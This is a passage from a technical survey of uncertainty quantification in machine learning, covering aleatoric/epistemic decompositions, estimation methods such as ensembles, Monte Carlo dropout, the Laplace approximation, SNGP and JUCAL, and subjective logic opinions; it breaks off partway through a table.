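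Wimmer and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. They increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images in CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimates started high, which they should not have done, and fell as data was added. Epistemic estimates were low overall, even for small training sets and poor predictions. The results also depended on how the researchers obtained their models. When models trained on images of rectangles were given images of random polygons, almost all the added uncertainty was epistemic with one method, while both parts rose with another. The experiments therefore test the measures and the methods together, and can't show that the measures alone are at fault.

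### Should the parts add up?

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that a predictor with no data should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both measures run from 0 to 1 bit, both equal 1 bit, and subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty. But the unknown process may well be a fair coin, which has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. On their account, the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true noise.

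Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, defend adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by defining both in terms of expected loss. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best current prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the true probabilities were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, so the two parts sum to the total by definition. The newcomer's 0.28 bits is then the amount by which learning the coin's bias would reduce the expected loss.

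This defence works only if we reject the premise that complete ignorance means maximum epistemic uncertainty. The newcomer knows nothing about the coin's bias, but learning it would only modestly improve the next prediction. It makes sense for epistemic uncertainty to be additive if it measures the value of information, but there is little reason to expect this if it measures ignorance.

*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) drops the additive relationship. It measures uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. If a forecaster is confident that an outcome is extremely noisy, the region for the outcome is large but the region for its unknown parameters is small, so total and epistemic uncertainty need not rise and fall together.

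### Variance and distance for classes

Sale and colleagues' 2024 paper also applies variance to classes, by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The outcome for class k is 1 if the class occurs and 0 otherwise, and a yes-or-no outcome with probability q_k has a variance of q_k(1 − q_k). The law of total variance then gives

q̄_k(1 − q̄_k) = E[q_k(1 − q_k)] + Var(q_k)

Summing each term over the classes gives the total, aleatoric and epistemic measures. Shifting the beliefs no longer changes the epistemic part, and the aleatoric part now rises as beliefs move towards equal probabilities. But the flat distribution still doesn't maximise epistemic uncertainty. Sale and colleagues also say that the total rises when beliefs spread out, which can't be right, because this total too depends only on the average.

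Reporting uncertainty separately for each class can be useful. In one example, the task was to identify a patient's type of cancer from a scan of their tumours. Epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. The researchers suggest that a doctor could label more scans of those two cancers rather than of every class.

A second alternative drops addition altogether. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, ask how far one would have to move the predictor's beliefs to remove a given kind of uncertainty. To remove epistemic uncertainty, one moves all the belief onto a single set of class probabilities. To remove aleatoric uncertainty, one moves it onto models that are certain of a class, though they may be certain of different ones. To remove both, one moves it onto a single model that is certain of a single class.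 The distance is the amount of belief moved multiplied by how far it travels, known as the Wasserstein distance. With the simplest choice of distance between classes, the measures are

- total = 1 − max_k q̄_k
- aleatoric = 1 − E[max_k q_k]
- epistemic = ½ min_r E[Σ_k |q_k − r_k|]

where r ranges over all sets of class probabilities.

If two models give the positive class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the midpoint is 0.7 and the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The aleatoric part is also 0.3. The epistemic part is 0.1, because each model's probability is 0.1 from the midpoint. The two parts sum to 0.4, which is more than the total.

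This 2023 proposal also changes one of the requirements. Epistemic uncertainty must now peak where mutual information already does, which is when belief is split equally between models that are certain of different classes, as with the coin that has either two heads or two tails.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose replacing the distance from each model to the average with the average divergence between pairs of models, E[KL(q ‖ q′)]. Sale and colleagues object that this measure has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if one model gives zero probability to a class to which another gives a positive probability.

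### Any proper scoring rule

Entropy and variance are two cases of a more general construction based on scoring rules. A scoring rule is a loss ℓ(q, y) for predicting the probabilities q when the outcome is y. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011).

Some natural-looking losses are not proper. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster who reports a probability q of heads loses 1 − q after heads and q after tails. The expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting that heads is certain. Squaring the losses moves the minimum to q = 0.7, the true probability.

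Let L(q, p) be the expected loss of reporting q when the true probabilities are p. This splits into two parts:

L(q, p) = L(p, p) + [L(q, p) − L(p, p)]

The first part is the loss that remains even with the true probabilities. The second is the excess loss from reporting something else, which is never negative if the rule is proper. The truth is unknown, so one lets each plausible model stand in for it in turn, while always reporting the average q̄:

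- total = E[L(q̄, q)]
- aleatoric = E[L(q, q)]
- epistemic = total − aleatoric

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, apply this to three losses. Logarithmic loss gives back the entropy split. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the classes, gives the variance split. Zero-one loss, which is 1 if the most probable class is wrong and 0 if it is right, gives the same total and aleatoric parts as the distance-based measures but a different epistemic part:

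epistemic = E[max_k q_k] − max_k q̄_k

This is zero whenever all the models give the same class the highest probability, however much their probabilities differ. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, because any report that gives the right class the highest probability scores equally well. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) derives a similar family for strictly proper rules, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to numerical outcomes.

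The measures differ as follows for two pairs of models. Each cell lists total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with the logarithmic values in nats.

| Measure | Models predict 0.99 and 0.01 | Models predict 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss (entropy) | 0.693, 0.056, 0.637 | 0.611, 0.587, 0.024 |
| Brier score (variance) | 0.50, 0.02, 0.48 | 0.42, 0.40, 0.02 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.30, 0.30, 0 |
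| Wasserstein distance | 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 |

Hofman and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task. For selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer its most uncertain cases, they proved that the system should rank cases by total uncertainty, computed with the same loss used to score its answers. This makes sense because a wrong answer is equally bad whether noise or ignorance caused it. The result also casts doubt on the common practice of testing aleatoric and epistemic measures by how well they perform in selective prediction.

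Mutual information did best at detecting out-of-distribution images. In one test, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 also received images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The score was the probability that a random CIFAR-100 image had higher epistemic uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. It was 0.860 for mutual information, 0.852 for the Brier measure and 0.762 for the zero-one measure. But when the task was choosing which images to label next, the zero-one measure did best on every dataset the paper shows. The paper's explanation is that a label is most informative when the models favour different classes.

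### One law, and what it leaves out

Alamri and colleagues show that the entropy and variance splits are the same law with two measures of distance. Each outcome can be treated as a prediction that gives one class a probability of 1. The average distance from the outcomes to the models' average prediction equals the average distance from the models' predictions to that average, plus the average distance from each outcome to the prediction of the model it was drawn from. Squared distance gives the law of total variance, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the entropy split.

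On this view, Wimmer and colleagues' properties are requirements on the loss. Alamri and colleagues prove that only quadratic losses, such as the Brier score, leave disagreement unchanged whenever beliefs shift without changing their spread. But with two classes, no quadratic loss can impose an unlimited penalty for giving probability to an outcome that almost never happens, as logarithmic loss does, so a user has to choose between the two properties.

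They also add a third term, which compares the models with the truth. They imagine drawing outcomes from the models' predictions and scoring the true probabilities p against them. They call the expected loss the subjective risk, because the outcomes come from the models' beliefs rather than from the world. With logarithmic loss it is −Σ_k q̄_k log p_k, which splits into

subjective risk = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + mutual information + E[H(q)]

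The first term is the grounding mentioned earlier. It compares the distributions in the opposite order from excess risk, so it is largest when the models assign high probability to outcomes that rarely occur.

Suppose two models both give an outcome a probability of 0.99, but the true probability is 0.1. Their mutual information is zero and their expected entropy is 0.056 nats, so the usual split gives no epistemic uncertainty and very little aleatoric uncertainty. The grounding term is 2.22 nats, but this error cannot be detected from the two models' predictions alone.

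## Estimating the two parts with several models or with distance from the data

The variance and entropy splits require several models, each with its own estimate of the noise. The standard method is to add an output for the noise to a network and then produce several versions of that network. Some other methods use a single network and estimate epistemic uncertainty from an input's distance to the training data. Others train a second network to predict the first one's errors.

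### An output for the noise

For a numerical outcome, the network has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², which both depend on the input. Training treats each observed value y as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The network learns the variance from the size of its own errors, so the training examples don't need noise labels. Suppose a prediction is off by 3. The loss is 4.5 if the network predicted a variance of 1, 1.6 if it predicted 9, and 2.3 if it predicted 100. The variance that minimizes the loss is the squared error for a single example, and the average squared error for many similar examples.

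A large predicted variance also reduces the influence of errors on training. Each example pulls on the predicted mean with strength (y − μ)/σ², so an error of 3 pulls one ninth as hard at a variance of 9 as at a variance of 1. Kendall and Gal call this "learned loss attenuation". Noisy or mislabelled examples have less influence, while the logarithm penalises the network for treating every example as noisy. In a test of estimating depth from single photographs, a version of this loss based on absolute errors reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but barely changed the root-mean-square error.

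The variance output counts any remaining error as noise, including errors that a better model would avoid. If a network memorises its training examples, its errors on them are close to zero, so the variance it learns is too small. Giving less weight to errors where the predicted variance is large can also slow learning, because those examples then do little to correct a bad mean. On an unfamiliar input, the predicted variance is an extrapolation and may be as wrong as the predicted mean.

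### Noise on the scores of a classifier

A softmax output already expresses noise, since a probability of 0.5 means that the outcome varies. Kendall and Gal wanted the discount for noisy examples as well. Their classifier outputs a score f_k and a noise level σ_k for each class. One adds random normal noise ε to the scores T times, applies softmax each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. If c is the correct class, the loss is

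loss = −log [ (1/T) Σ_t softmax(f + σ ε_t)_c ]

This takes little compute because the network runs only once. Suppose there are two classes and the first one's score is higher by 4. Without noise, the first class gets a probability of 0.98, and the loss is 4.0 nats if the label is the second class. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the difference between the scores lowers the averaged probability to about 0.82 and the loss for the same label to 1.7 nats.

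However, a score difference of 1.5 with no noise also gives a probability of 0.82. The loss depends only on the averaged probability, so even unlimited labels could not distinguish the two descriptions. The noise level is therefore more useful as an aid to training than as a measurement. The gains were small in Kendall and Gal's tests. On street scenes, modelling the noise raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.1% to 67.4%, and also averaging over several models raised it to 67.5%.

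### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping it on during prediction. The same input then goes through the network T times, with different units off each time, and the variance or entropy split can be applied to the T outputs as if they came from T models.

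Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout is equivalent to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions. But the approximation can be poor. Suppose a network consists of one weight w, which dropout keeps 90% of the time, and the true relation is y = 2x with no noise. Training settles on w = 2, because w has no effect on the passes that drop it. The network then predicts 2x in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest. The epistemic variance is 0.36x², and more data does not reduce it.

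Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) raise a similar objection in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, but people often fix the dropout rate in advance. Larger networks can learn to give similar answers whichever units are off, so the spread of their answers can still shrink. It did shrink in Kendall and Gal's depth experiments, which trained networks on parts of one dataset, Make3D, and also tested them on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes.

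| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Kendall and Gal concluded that more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, and that only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. The table supports this, but the network trained on all the data had less epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar scenes (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar ones (7.73), so no single threshold would identify the unfamiliar scenes for both networks. In a similar classification experiment, the aleatoric estimate also rose on unfamiliar scenes, from 0.111 to 0.264, though the epistemic estimate rose more, almost ninefold.

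Monte Carlo dropout requires no extra training, but each prediction takes T passes. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image with one pass, and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, but Kendall and Gal's hardware lacked the memory for this. Using only a few passes mainly harms the epistemic estimate. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) sampled from a Bayesian network with normally distributed weights and found that the average entropy was stable with few samples, while mutual information on unfamiliar images needed many more. They replaced sampling with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance through every layer, which was up to 3,900 times faster on small processors.

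### Deep ensembles

An ensemble takes more computation but is even simpler. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. A neural network has many good solutions, and these random choices affect which one training finds. Each network is trained on the whole dataset. A common alternative is to train each one on a random resample of the data, but a resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which made the results worse.

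Each network in the ensemble has its own output for the noise variance. On twenty points from a noisy cubic curve, the variance from a trained noise output was a better guide to uncertainty than disagreement between networks that predicted only a mean. Combining the two helped most in regions far from the data. An ensemble of five needs five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five passes per prediction, though the runs and passes can be done in parallel.

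The main weakness is that the members can agree on an input unlike anything in their training data. They usually share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, so they may also share mistakes. Suppose all the training points lie between −1 and 1, and three members classify a point by its position x, scoring the positive class 2x, 3x and 4x and the negative class 0. At x = 0.5, their probabilities for the positive class are 0.73, 0.82 and 0.88. At x = 10, the scores are much further apart, at 20, 30 and 40, but softmax turns all three into probabilities of almost exactly 1. Mutual information is then practically zero, even though the point is far outside the training range.

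Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) saw this in trained networks in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They trained an ensemble of ten networks to separate two groups of points in a plane, then tested it on a third group well away from both. The ensemble was uncertain near the boundary between the two training groups but confident about the third group. Monte Carlo dropout failed in the same way.

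### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one network that has already been through ordinary training. It measures how far the weights could move before the network fitted the data noticeably worse. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight precisely. If the loss hardly changes, many values are plausible. One then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with covariance

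Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, λ comes from the prior, and I is the identity matrix. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) gives this formula for a network's last layer. Weights drawn from the distribution provide the several models.

For example, suppose a classifier gives the positive class a score of wx, training finds w = 3, and the loss near that value rises as (w − 3)²/8. The second derivative is 1/4, so if we ignore the prior, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. About 6.7% of the distribution over w lies below zero, where the prediction reverses, so the averaged probability of the positive class approaches 93.3% as x grows. The three-member ensemble approached 100% because none of its members had a negative weight.

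This matters for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Far from the data, these networks' scores tend to grow in proportion to distance. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) applies the approximation to the last layer alone, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that even this reduced the networks' overconfidence. But as the example shows, confidence may level off at a value that is still much too high.

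The obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. A last layer that connects 512 features to 10 classes has 5,120 weights and a Hessian of 26 million entries, which is manageable. For whole networks, *Laplace Redux* (2021) describes keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, or building each layer's block from two much smaller matrices, which it says can still be crude. The method works on a finished network and requires no retraining.

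The diagonal version ignores relationships between weights, which is a problem when they vary together, as *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes. Even the full version describes the neighbourhood of only one solution, while an ensemble samples several. The last-layer version treats the features from earlier layers as certain, so it gives an unfamiliar input the same estimated uncertainty as a familiar one if both have the same features.

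### Networks with a random index

Dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation all choose a model at random and then make a prediction with it. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, write this as a single function with two random inputs:

Y = g(x; z, ε)

The epistemic index z selects a hypothesis about the process, and the aleatoric index ε produces the noise within that hypothesis. In the earlier parcel example, g is 2 + ε when z = 1 and 4 + √3 ε when z = 2, where ε is a standard normal draw. In a deep ensemble, z identifies the member, and in a dropout network it identifies the units that are dropped.

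The first index comes from epistemic neural networks, an earlier framework in which a network receives a random z alongside its ordinary input. The distribution of z stays fixed, and training changes the weights so that predictions depend less and less on z as data accumulate. If changing z still changes the prediction at some input, the network has epistemic uncertainty there. Guilhoto and colleagues added ε so that the noise distribution could have any shape.

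They prefer mutual information to variance for the epistemic part because hypotheses can differ in more than their means. Suppose that under one hypothesis a parcel takes 2 or 6 days with equal probability. Under the other, it takes 4 days with probability 3/4, and 0 or 8 days with probability 1/8 each. Both have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. Because the means are equal, the epistemic variance is zero. Yet a single delivery would show which hypothesis was right, and if they are equally plausible, the mutual information is 1 bit.

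For continuous outcomes, mutual information usually has no exact formula. Guilhoto and colleagues compute a lower bound for ensembles whose members each predict a mixture of normal distributions. They subtract an upper bound on the members' average entropy from a lower bound on the total entropy. The result is not tight. For example, if all members predict the same normal distribution for a single number, the true mutual information is zero but the bound is about −0.15 nats. This gap is tolerable if one only needs to rank inputs. In three tests of choosing which data to collect, the bound matched or beat all four alternatives.

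They also proved that mutual information goes to zero as data accumulate, if the model can represent the true process and training finds the right weights. They claim only that it "can remain large" on unfamiliar inputs. Nothing forces different values of z to give different predictions on those inputs, so these networks can fail in the same way as ensembles.

### Distance from the training data

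One can measure an input's distance from the training data directly, rather than rely on several models to disagree far from the data. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily as inputs move away from the training data. They justify this by the worst case: if nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, predicting equal probabilities for all classes minimises the greatest possible expected loss. They acknowledge that this is conservative, since a network trained on trucks would reasonably favour "truck" for a pickup.

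A Gaussian process has the desired behaviour built in. It is a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar values, and observations reduce the uncertainty mainly in their neighbourhood. With one noise-free observation and a common choice of similarity function, the variance at distance d is

variance = 1 − exp(−d²)

This is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. But Gaussian processes tend to perform poorly on raw images or text, so Liu and colleagues used one as the last layer of a neural network.

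Their method is called SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process). The new last layer applies cosines with fixed random weights to the network's features, which gives a vector Φ, and learns only the weights that convert Φ into scores. SNGP estimates the covariance Σ of those learned weights with a Laplace approximation, and the variance of a score is Φᵀ Σ Φ. It then divides the scores by the square root of 1 + (π/8) × variance before applying softmax. If two classes have scores that differ by 4, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 when the variance is zero, and about 0.75 and 0.25 when it is 30. The scores also shrink towards zero far from the data.

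All of this takes one pass through the network. The original version of the work, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), reports only a small increase in running time.

### Why features must preserve distance

The last layer measures distance between features, so it can't distinguish inputs that the earlier layers map to the same features. This problem is called feature collapse. Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Only x₁ matters for the label, and x₂ is always zero in training. A network can classify perfectly with x₁ as its only feature. But the unfamiliar input (1, 50) then has the same feature as the familiar input (1, 0), so a Gaussian process on top of the network is equally certain about both.

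To prevent it, Liu and colleagues require the distance between two inputs' features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs, d:

L₁ d ≤ distance between features ≤ L₂ d

The lower limit prevents feature collapse. The upper limit prevents tiny, meaningless changes to an input from moving its features a long way.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which output x + g(x), their input plus a learned correction. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1, they can't cancel the difference between the inputs. Each block then multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. SNGP limits α by spectral normalisation. At each training step, it estimates the most that a layer's weights can stretch a vector, and scales the weights down if this factor exceeds a chosen limit.

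The guarantee weakens with depth. If α is 0.5, ten blocks could multiply a distance by anything from 0.001 to 58. Layers that reduce the number of dimensions must also lose some distances, and Liu and colleagues say that preserving distance exactly would be undesirable because it would restrict what the network can learn. The choice of distance also matters. Shifting a photograph of a dog slightly may change many pixels even though it still shows a dog, while a small change to an image of a digit may turn it into a different digit.

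The experiments give mixed evidence that spectral normalisation is necessary. Liu and colleagues measured the probability that a random unfamiliar input would receive higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. For a language model that had to recognise requests outside the 150 services it was trained on, this probability was 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.969 with spectral normalisation as well. But for a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on pictures of house numbers, it was 0.964 with the layer alone and 0.960 with both. Most of the improvement on images came from the Gaussian process layer.

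Among other single-network methods, DUQ uses the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class, and DDU uses the density of the training features around the input's features. Gillis and Trappenberg rate such methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than ensembles. None of them can detect a bad fit from distance alone. In the germination example, the training seeds cover the whole temperature range, so every new seed is close to the training data, but the logistic regression is wrong about all of them.

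### Predicting the excess error

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, address this by estimating excess risk, the loss that a better predictor could avoid. The name stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. With a fixed training set, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the main predictor as usual.
2. Calculate its loss on each example in a separate set that it has not seen.
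3. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict that loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss.

In the germination example, the main predictor gives every seed a one-third chance of germinating. Its loss is 1.58 bits for each seed in the middle third of the range, all of which germinate, and 0.58 bits for each other seed. A flexible error predictor can learn this pattern. The true noise is zero, so the predicted losses are entirely epistemic. Their average is 0.92 bits, which is correct.

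The final step, subtracting the noise, is the difficult one. If the process is known to have no noise, one subtracts zero. If one can repeat a measurement at the same input, half the squared difference between two results equals the noise variance on average. If neither is possible, Lahlou and colleagues suggest subtracting nothing and treating the predicted loss as a cautious upper estimate of the epistemic part. This may be adequate for ranking inputs with similar noise, but it doesn't separate the two parts, because without further assumptions one outcome per input isn't enough to tell whether a large loss came from noise or from a bad prediction.

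The error predictor also has to generalise to new inputs, and it can learn about errors in a new region only from labelled examples there or from other information about the region. This is easier when a system repeatedly chooses data to label, because each new example can be used to measure the main model's error before the model trains on it. But retraining on that example usually reduces the error at the same input, so the earlier measurement goes out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs, such as the density of the training data nearby and the variance of an ensemble or Gaussian process. In their tests, the original input alone was not enough.

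### Calibrating the two parts separately

How much an ensemble's members disagree depends on choices such as the learning rate and regularisation strength, which engineers usually make for other reasons. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that an ensemble may therefore overstate noise while understating ignorance. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one constant, so it makes predictions either all more confident or all less confident.

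JUCAL adjusts a trained ensemble with two constants. If f_m is the vector of scores from member m and f̄ is the average over the members, the new prediction is the average of

softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ f_m] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ is a temperature for the individual members and mainly changes the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ multiplies each member's distance from the average score, which changes how much the members disagree. JUCAL tries a grid of values for both and keeps the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on a separate set of labelled examples.

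The following table shows the averaged probability of the first of two classes when two members put its score ahead by the amounts shown.

| Adjustment | Members disagree (1 and 3) | Members agree (2 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| One temperature of 2 for the averaged prediction | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| JUCAL with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Temperature scaling makes both predictions much less confident. JUCAL can reduce confidence only where the members disagree, so it can also change which inputs count as the most uncertain.

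Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. Compared with earlier calibration methods, JUCAL reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% and the number of classes needed to include the right answer with high confidence by up to 20%. On most datasets, an ensemble of five models with JUCAL did better than one of fifty with temperature scaling, and took about a tenth of the computation to run. The adjustment took a few minutes on CPUs, while training the models had taken 3,800 hours on GPUs.

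The two estimates also changed with the amount of training data roughly as expected. For the fifty-member ensembles, the epistemic estimate was lower on all six tasks with the full training data than with a tenth of it, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. Heiss and colleagues used fairly large calibration sets, and it is unclear how well two constants would work with only a few labelled examples.

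But the calibration loss depends only on the averaged prediction, so the fit can be good even if the division into two parts is wrong. The constants are fitted on examples similar to the training data, and using them on unfamiliar inputs assumes that disagreement there needs the same correction. If all the members give an unfamiliar input the same scores, c₂ has no effect, because there is no disagreement to enlarge.

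## Subjective opinions: belief mass, vacuity and base rates

Ensembles estimate ignorance from disagreement between their models, and distance-based methods estimate it from an input's distance to the data. Subjective logic represents ignorance with a separate number, called vacuity, alongside the support for each outcome. The idea comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book.

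### Mass on sets of outcomes

Ordinary probability requires us to divide a total of one among the individual outcomes, even if we have no reason to divide it one way rather than another. Dempster–Shafer theory lets us assign some of it to a set of outcomes instead. Each non-empty set X has a mass m(X) of zero or more, and the masses add up to one. Mass on a set represents evidence that the outcome is in the set, but doesn't favour any member over the others. Mass on the set of all outcomes therefore represents ignorance.

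An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The belief mass for the colour of a randomly drawn ball is 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. If we knew only that the urn held some mixture of the three colours, we would put all the mass on {red, black, yellow}.

The belief in a set X is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside X. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap with X:

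Bel(X) = Σ_{Y ⊆ X} m(Y)

Pl(X) = Σ_{Y ∩ X ≠ ∅} m(Y)

Black has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3, because the only mass that could support it is on {black, yellow}. Red's belief and plausibility are both 1/3. People usually read the two numbers as lower and upper bounds on a probability. This is correct for the urn, because it may hold anything from 0 to 60 black balls.

### Binomial and multinomial opinions

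The computer scientist Audun Jøsang built subjective logic on this theory. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, dates the idea to 1996 and a doctoral project that needed a formal model of trust. A binomial opinion about a proposition x consists of four numbers, (b, d, u, a):

- b is the belief mass for x, equal to Bel(x).
- d is the disbelief, the belief mass for "not x".
- u is the vacuity, the mass that supports neither, equal to Pl(x) − Bel(x).
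- a is the base rate, the probability of x before any evidence specific to the case.

The first three satisfy b + d + u = 1. To get a single probability, one gives x a share of the vacuity equal to its base rate:

P = b + a u

The result is the projected probability. Two opinions can have the same projected probability but very different vacuity, as the two coin tossers from the start of this report show. The newcomer, who has never tossed the coin, has the opinion (0, 0, 1, ½). We can convert the veteran's counts of heads and tails into masses by dividing each count by the total plus 2, where 2 is the weight that Jøsang conventionally gives the base rate. After 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, the veteran's opinion is (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0002, ½). Both opinions project to 0.5. Jøsang (2013) makes a similar contrast, in an early draft of the book *Subjective Logic*, between a fair coin and the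 chance of life on a planet in a particular solar system.

The base rate contributes most to the projected probability when vacuity is high. In an example from *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018), two sources share a base rate of 0.1. The first has the masses (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), so its projected probability is 0.13, of which 0.08 comes from the base rate. The second has the masses (0.68, 0.22, 0.10) and a projected probability of 0.69, of which only 0.01 comes from the base rate.

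An opinion with u = 1 is vacuous, and one with u = 0 is dogmatic. A dogmatic opinion is equivalent to an ordinary probability. If b = 1, it is equivalent to "true" in ordinary logic, and if d = 1, it is equivalent to "false".

A multinomial opinion extends this to K outcomes. It has a belief mass b_k and a base rate a_k for each outcome and a single vacuity u. The belief masses and the vacuity add up to one, as do the base rates, and the projected probabilities are

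P_k = b_k + a_k u

Jøsang (2016), in *Decision Making Under Vagueness and Uncertainty*, gives an opinion with a belief mass of 0.2 on each of three outcomes, a vacuity of 0.4, and base rates of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The evidence favours no outcome, but the base rates make the projected probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Evidential neural networks, described in a later section, output multinomial opinions like this one.

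### Vacuity, vagueness and dissonance

Opinions can also put mass on sets of outcomes, as in Dempster–Shafer theory, and Jøsang calls such opinions hyper-opinions. Suppose a colour-blind observer watches someone draw balls from an urn and can tell only that each ball is red or green. That evidence supports the set {red, green}. To find the projected probabilities, one divides the mass on each set among its members in proportion to their base rates. With a mass of 0.8 on {red, green}, a vacuity of 0.2 and equal base rates for red, green and black, the projected probabilities are 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067.

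With this flexibility, the number of possible belief masses grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. For K outcomes, 2^K − 2 sets can receive belief mass, not counting the empty set and the set of all outcomes. That is 6 sets for three outcomes and 1,022 for ten.

Jøsang, Cho and Chen, in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (2018), distinguish three ways an opinion can be inconclusive. Vacuity is a lack of evidence. Vagueness is the total belief mass on sets of two or more outcomes, and it comes from evidence that doesn't distinguish between the outcomes in a set. Dissonance is a conflict between belief masses that support different outcomes.

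More observations always reduce vacuity but may not reduce vagueness. After 98 balls that all looked "red or green", the colour-blind observer's vacuity is only 0.02, but the vagueness is 0.98. An instrument that distinguishes red from green would help this observer more than seeing another hundred balls.

To calculate dissonance, one first measures how evenly two belief masses match:

Bal(j, k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k)

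This balance is 1 if the masses are equal and 0 if one of them is zero. For an opinion without vagueness, the dissonance is

Σ_k b_k · [ Σ_{j≠k} b_j Bal(j, k) / Σ_{j≠k} b_j ]

The fraction in brackets is the average balance between outcome k and the other outcomes, weighted by the other outcomes' belief masses. The outer sum weights each of these averages by the belief mass of outcome k. With masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for example, the balance between the first two outcomes is 2/3, so the dissonance is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.6.

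The table shows five opinions about three outcomes with equal base rates.

| Belief masses | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy of projected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
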